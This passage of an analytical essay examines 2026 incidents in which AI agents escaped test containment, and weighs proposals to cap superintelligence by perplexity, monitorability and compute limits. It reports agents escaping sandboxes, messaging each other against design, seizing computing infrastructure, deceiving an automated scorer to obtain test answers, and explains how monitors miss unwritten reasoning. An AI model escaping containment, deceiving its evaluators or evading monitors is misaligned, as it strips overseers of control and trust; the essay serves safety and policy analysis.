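We can't conclude from this that agents misbehave in 8% of ordinary jobs, because the models' safeguards were off. A released product usually has filters that block some harmful actions and a user who may notice others. The average also depends on the mix of models. Hindustan Times reports that of 19 actions AISI recorded in August, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but we can't tell which model misbehaves more often without knowing how many runs each had.

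Even a much lower rate could cause a lot of trouble. As a hypothetical example, if safeguards reduced it a thousandfold, a million runs would still produce about 82 incidents. Nobody has published a comparable rate for agents in everyday use.

Reports from everyday use don't provide a rate either. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes two agents from xAI that made 31 unsuccessful attempts in five days to get into apps on employees' accounts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above its previous peak of 10.5 in March. But the centre tracks reported incidents, and people probably reported more of them after the Hugging Face attack made the news.

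### Were these engineering errors?

On the more optimistic reading, the 2026 incidents were mostly engineering mistakes that companies found and fixed. Constantin calls the Irregular cases "a sandbox failure rather than an escape" and treats a badly configured test environment as a problem of managing suppliers. On this reading, four developers losing control of their models is mostly one piece of evidence about Irregular rather than four about AI.

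Companies did respond to these failures. Irregular says it has fixed all the issues it knows about. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved in the July attack and tightened its infrastructure controls, even though this slowed its research. The pause in September was also expensive. These responses count against the strongest version of Vinge's argument about competition, since at least one leading company accepted slower research to restore its barriers. But OpenAI also wants shared limits so that cautious developers don't fall behind, which suggests that it doesn't expect to keep slowing down alone.

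An employee of the security company Forescout writes in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that it is useful to find these weaknesses during tests, before criminals use similar methods. Engineers in other fields have also learned a great deal from accidents.

The timing fits the optimistic reading less well. The September escape happened two months after OpenAI tightened its controls. At Epoch AI, agents reached the real website again three days after the first incident, even though the testers had moved the experiment to a copy of the site. A company can fix one weakness completely and still leave others open, so correcting an error doesn't necessarily mean the next barrier will hold.

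The earlier calculation about sites guarding superintelligences assumed that lapses at different sites were independent. In the Irregular cases, however, one contractor's mistake let out models from four developers. Shared suppliers make it easier to fix a fault everywhere at once, but they also mean that several superintelligences could get out in the same month, which would be harder to deal with than escapes spread over time.

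### Will stronger systems get out too?

The more pessimistic reading is that if people couldn't contain these agents, they have little chance of containing a superintelligence. "They can't even align or control their AIs today", Kokotajlo wrote in a post quoted by CBS News. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated it, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

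This reading is persuasive about barriers like OpenAI's, because if an agent can defeat one, a more capable agent with the same aim probably can too, unless the company improves the barrier faster than the AI improves. It is much less persuasive as a claim about all barriers. OpenAI needed its test environment to be useful and reasonably cheap, and nobody has shown that the same agents could escape a sealed vault.

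Public reports also overrepresent escapes, because failed attempts usually don't make the news and companies haven't published how often their agents made them. The many reported escapes could be a small fraction of all attempts.

Both sides can cite the ability of today's systems. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News that AI will take years, if not decades, to match people comprehensively, and Mitchell is similarly sceptical. If they are right, companies have time to improve their barriers. But it would also mean that AI far below people in general ability has already got past a barrier built by one of the world's leading AI companies, and a superintelligence would be far harder to contain.

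On balance, the incidents are good evidence that companies don't reliably maintain containment under present working conditions. They provide little evidence about whether a much stricter design could work, and none about whether physics or mathematics forbids one.

### Comparing the July attack with a takeover attempt

Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course that an AI takeover attempt would. According to the summary he and Wiblin published, it lacked two main escalations: the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they didn't aim to take over completely.

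OpenAI meant to keep its agents from communicating with one another, but investigators found that 1,206 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to AND Magazine. Russell says the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

The evidence also supports Christiano's point about what was missing. METR and Redwood found signs of deception in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, but the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people, and their goal was only to get the answers to a test. Some agreed to end their own runs so that the group could learn from the result. A single copy has little reason to protect itself when hundreds of others are pursuing the same goal, so guards shouldn't assume that an agent willing to shut down is harmless.

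The agents' narrow goal limited what they did after containment failed, but this offers little reassurance because the barrier no longer restrained them. People could still stop the agents, however, and Hugging Face did so before OpenAI knew anything was wrong. A takeover attempt would have to survive such a response, and the July attack doesn't show that these agents could have done so.

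## Could a limit on superintelligence be measured, agreed and kept?

OpenAI, whose agents carried out the July attack, has since proposed a limit on how intelligent AI should become. In the company's post of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggest two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first would limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, though the limits could rise as safety techniques earn more confidence and human abilities grow. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold, or stated level of ability. They suggest that the test for the first threshold focus on monitorability, which means how well people can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing.

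A cap of this kind limits an AI's ability rather than its freedom, so it should make the AI's plans easier to foresee. But Altman and Brockman don't say whether they would compare the AI with people working alone or with people using AI tools. The second comparison would allow a much more capable AI.

### Why limit an AI that is perfectly aligned?

Altman and Brockman would apply the limit even to "perfectly aligned AI", whose aims agree completely with what people intended, because they think something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control. They don't explain how that could happen, but suppose a government asks such a superintelligence to redesign its tax system. The plan it receives is so intricate that no official can follow it, and only another superintelligence could give a second opinion. The officials could reject whatever they can't follow and lose most of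 the machine's benefit, or approve the plan on trust and in effect let the machine set the taxes.

One objection is that people intend to stay in control, so a perfectly aligned AI would share that intention and propose only plans they could follow. By this definition, an AI that took decisions away from people was never perfectly aligned. But nobody could confirm that an AI so much more intelligent than they are met the definition. The claim is therefore more convincing as a reason for caution about AI that seems aligned than as a statement about AI that is. The claim also brings OpenAI closer to Suleyman, who argued in January that people need enforceable limits as well as alignment.

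### The level, the checker and the penalty

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that they also leave the role of governments open. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted in his own post that this was "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh on a first draft, but the proposed limit doesn't yet restrict anybody, because it has no number and no rule for raising it.

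The checker and the penalty matter as much as the number. Suppose a developer would gain *G* by secretly exceeding the limit. Inspectors catch it with probability *v*, cancel the gain and impose a penalty *L*. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − *v*)*G* > *vL*.

If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty slightly larger than the gain from cheating is enough to deter it. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain. A developer that expects superintelligence to make it the richest company in the world could hardly pay that much, so a limit would depend mainly on inspectors being likely to notice a violation early.

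### How perplexity works

OpenAI's preferred measure for setting thresholds is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Language models handle text as tokens, short pieces such as a word or part of a word. Given the beginning of a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

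Suppose a text contains three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A token with probability *p* contributes −log₂ *p* bits, so these contribute 1, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2. The perplexity is 2 raised to the power of this average, which is 4. A model that split its probability equally between four tokens each time, one of them correct, would have the same perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible.

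OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Each score is a log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and it is "held out", meaning that the models didn't train on it. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, a score of *s* corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^(−*s*) for the correct token, shown in the table's third column.

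| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | "Transformative capabilities" in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that began solving open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" |
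| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that a model acquires most of its ability in pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge collection of text, and that later techniques mainly draw this ability out. If so, a fall in perplexity is a sign of new abilities, even before anyone has thought of a test for them. He expects more new abilities in the 0.68–0.70 range but doesn't know what they will be.

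Pachocki worries that AI could start improving pretraining. Boaz Barak of OpenAI summarised this worry as a loop in which clever ideas lower the number, and models with a lower number are better at coming up with them. Pachocki thinks a burst of such advances could come as soon as 2027 and outpace progress on monitoring. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it.

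### Does perplexity track dangerous ability?

Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models improved enormously in that time through training after pretraining and through learning to reason at length. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that improvement. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Tools don't lower it either, so a model has the same score whether it is isolated or working as an agent with a company's passwords.

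The score also depends on which text is used. A model trained mainly on biology might be excellent at designing viruses but poor at predicting OpenAI's code. And the score has no natural connection to the gap between AI and people that Altman and Brockman want to limit. People are worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models, so by this measure machines overtook us years ago, long before they could do most of our jobs.

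Comparing models from different developers is harder still, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a 12-byte text a probability of 1/64, which is 6 bits. The first model treats the text as three tokens, so it averages 2 bits per token and its perplexity is 4. The second treats it as four tokens, so it averages 1.5 bits per token and its perplexity is about 2.8. The second model looks better because its perplexity is lower, although both predicted the text equally well. Suleyman has suggested reporting bits per byte, which would be 0.5 for both.

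Suleyman also showed that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and published a score of 0.819, similar to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies divide text into tokens the same way, so the scores are comparable. Most developers don't have that text, and InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. If OpenAI published the text, anyone could check the figures, but other developers' models might then train on it, deliberately or by accident, and get misleadingly low scores.

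A cap would also give developers close to the legal limit a reason to report a higher perplexity, after years of trying to lower it. They could easily do this by mixing random guesses into a model's predictions. If a model with a log-perplexity of 0.68 gave the guesses a weight of 10%, the probability of each correct token would fall by about a tenth, and the score would rise by about 0.105, to 0.785. The model would lose none of its knowledge, and its developer could remove the guesses at any time. To catch this, inspectors would need access to the model and its code, not just a reported number.

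The number is also hard to choose because nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go. It can't reach zero, since some text is unpredictable however good the model is. If the floor for OpenAI's text is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same step removes only about 17% of it. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and nobody can yet say what a limit of 0.70 would prevent.

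Even so, developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining and stop as soon as a model reaches the limit, whereas a test of hacking skill usually requires a finished agent. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for many possible limits. Perplexity is a good warning sign when a developer compares its successive models on the same text, but it is a poor limit on its own. Google DeepMind researchers also warned that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

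### Monitorability as the first test

People now monitor advanced models partly by reading their chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it acts or answers. A second AI usually does most of the reading and reports anything suspicious. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. In *an alien mind jakub pachocki warns us*, Mowshowitz described the lack of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra as alarming. His post was about an essay that Pachocki published three days after OpenAI launched the model. There had been leaks about design changes to OpenAI's models, and Mowshowitz thought Pachocki was hurrying to correct misunderstandings that could set off a "race to the bottom on monitorability".

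Pachocki predicts that as perplexity falls towards 0.70, the main methods of checking a model's alignment will degrade further and models will more often detect that they are being tested or trained. He suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as one milestone for going past the first limit.

A more capable model may be harder to monitor because it has to write less down. Suppose a harmful plan takes a model twenty written steps, and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of flagging each one. The monitor will catch the plan about 88% of the time. If a better model can do most of the planning without writing it down and needs only two written steps, the same monitor will catch the plan only 19% of the time.

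Testing monitorability would require examples of bad behaviour, so testers could have a model attempt forbidden things and count the attempts the monitor missed. If the monitor caught all of 299 attempts, they could be 95% confident that it would catch at least 99% of similar ones. Attempts outside the test might not be similar, because a model that knows it is being tested may write out its reasoning more helpfully than it would otherwise. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train models to pass, which might only teach them to hide their reasoning, as MIRI warned.

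Monitorability is still a sensible first requirement, because rules about what AI may do are not much use if the people enforcing them can't see what it does. In July, OpenAI took eight days to notice what its own agents were doing.

### Caps on computing power and prohibition

Aguirre would set legal caps on how much computation developers may use to train a model and how fast they may run it. Inspectors can count chips before training begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what perplexity a model will reach until it has been trained. But such caps weaken as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a fixed cap will allow the equivalent of about 180 times as much computation after five years. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus used this point to argue for limiting perplexity instead, saying that much of the acceleration in AI research seems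 to come from using computing power more efficiently rather than from using more of it.

A regulator could use both measures. Developers would need permission for any training run above a certain size, and would have to stop a run if the model reached the perplexity limit. A developer with an unusually efficient algorithm might stay below the size limit but would still reach the perplexity limit.

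The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This avoids having to decide, at least for now, how much smarter than people AI should be, but a law would still need a measurable threshold. A developer could be certain that a model met the institute's definition of superintelligence only after building it, so a reliable prohibition would have to cover something earlier, such as training runs above a certain size. A prohibition and a cap may therefore look much the same to an inspector, although the conditions for relaxing them differ.

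### Amodei's proposals for pacing

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow improvements in AI's capabilities, rather than stop them, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, coordination between developers in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

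In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into principles for legislation a few hours before OpenAI published its own proposal. Developers would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), government agencies or organisations they license would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Amodei would also block developers from training or deploying models that reached certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. This is close to OpenAI's second principle, but Amodei's plan is more specific about who would do the checking.

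He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to build the next one. If building each generation required the previous one, this wait would allow at most four to six generations a year, even if the building took no time. A waiting period therefore restricts fast self-improvement much more than ordinary development. It doesn't limit how much each generation can improve on the last, so an unusually large improvement could still take people by surprise.

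Anthropic has chosen to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei calls the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work produces about as much improvement as three months did a year earlier.

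Critics doubt that anyone could check these commitments. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the real one. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts. The company had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before its stock market listing, and presented it as a business risk. These are fair objections to a voluntary pause. They are also good arguments for Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators, who could check the schedule and the research themselves.

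thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more basic complaint. Anthropic says it encourages a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible, but thezvi thinks that its standards are still woefully inadequate and that it is racing to superintelligence at the same time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

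### Who would agree to a limit?

The leading developers have made some progress towards an agreement. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, and Microsoft followed OpenAI in publishing a perplexity score. If developers agreed to stop at 0.75, OpenAI would have to pause almost immediately and could lose its lead while Microsoft caught up from 0.819.

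Anthropic hasn't published its scores. thezvi notes that the company prefers tests of capability but hasn't named a specific alternative, and that securities law may stop it from publishing anything until 14 December, when the quiet period after its listing ends. In its listing documents, Anthropic states that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Developers who let anyone download their models would face a harder choice, because they can't withdraw a model later found to exceed the limit.

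Governments are less keen. President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei says that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Each country can therefore cite the other as a reason to reject a strict limit. An agreement between American companies could still gain several months, based on Amodei's estimate of their lead, but a permanent limit would need China's agreement.

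### Two routes to failure

Even a strict agreement would leave some risk. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017), Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum used a fault tree, an engineering diagram that traces a disaster back to the events that could cause it. In one part of the tree, containment fails if people don't try to contain the AI, or if they try and it escapes.

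Let *u* be the chance that a developer uses no containment, and *e* the chance that an AI escapes when the developer does use it. The overall chance of failure is

*u* + (1 − *u*)*e*.

With *u* at 10% and *e* at 1%, the total is 10.9%. Perfect barriers would reduce it only to 10%. A treaty that halved the number of developers who used no containment would reduce it to about 6%, even with no better barriers. These figures are invented, but better barriers do little for a developer who decides not to use them. Shared standards and inspections address *u*, while most technical work on containment addresses *e*. A cap on ability might reduce both, since a less capable AI is easier to contain and its owner gives up less by containing it.

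The total chance of an escape also grows with the number of systems. If 100 systems each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep the total below 5%, each system's chance would have to be at most about one in 2,000. OpenAI wants a competitive market in which many companies succeed, partly to prevent a concentration of power. This aim is reasonable, but it means more systems to contain.

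Shared flaws change this calculation. Suppose all 100 systems have identical barriers, so that either all the barriers hold or all of them fail. The chance of any escape falls from 63% to 1%, but if one system escapes, all 100 escape together. The average number of escapes is one in both cases. If a single escaped superintelligence would be enough to take over, identical barriers are safer. If people could recapture one but not a hundred, different barriers may be better. The Irregular cases suggest that real systems are somewhere in between, with some shared weaknesses and some unique ones.

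Learning could make an even larger difference. Suppose developers start the 100 systems one after another, and what they learn from each makes the next 2% less likely to escape than the one before. The chance of at least one escape falls to about 35%, and it stays below 40% however many more systems follow. But if each new system is more capable, and therefore 2% more likely to escape than the last, the chance rises to about 96%. The outcome depends on whether guards improve faster than the machines do. The best argument for capability thresholds is that they could stop the machines from becoming more capable while the guards catch up, provided that the failures the guards learn from are small enough to survive.
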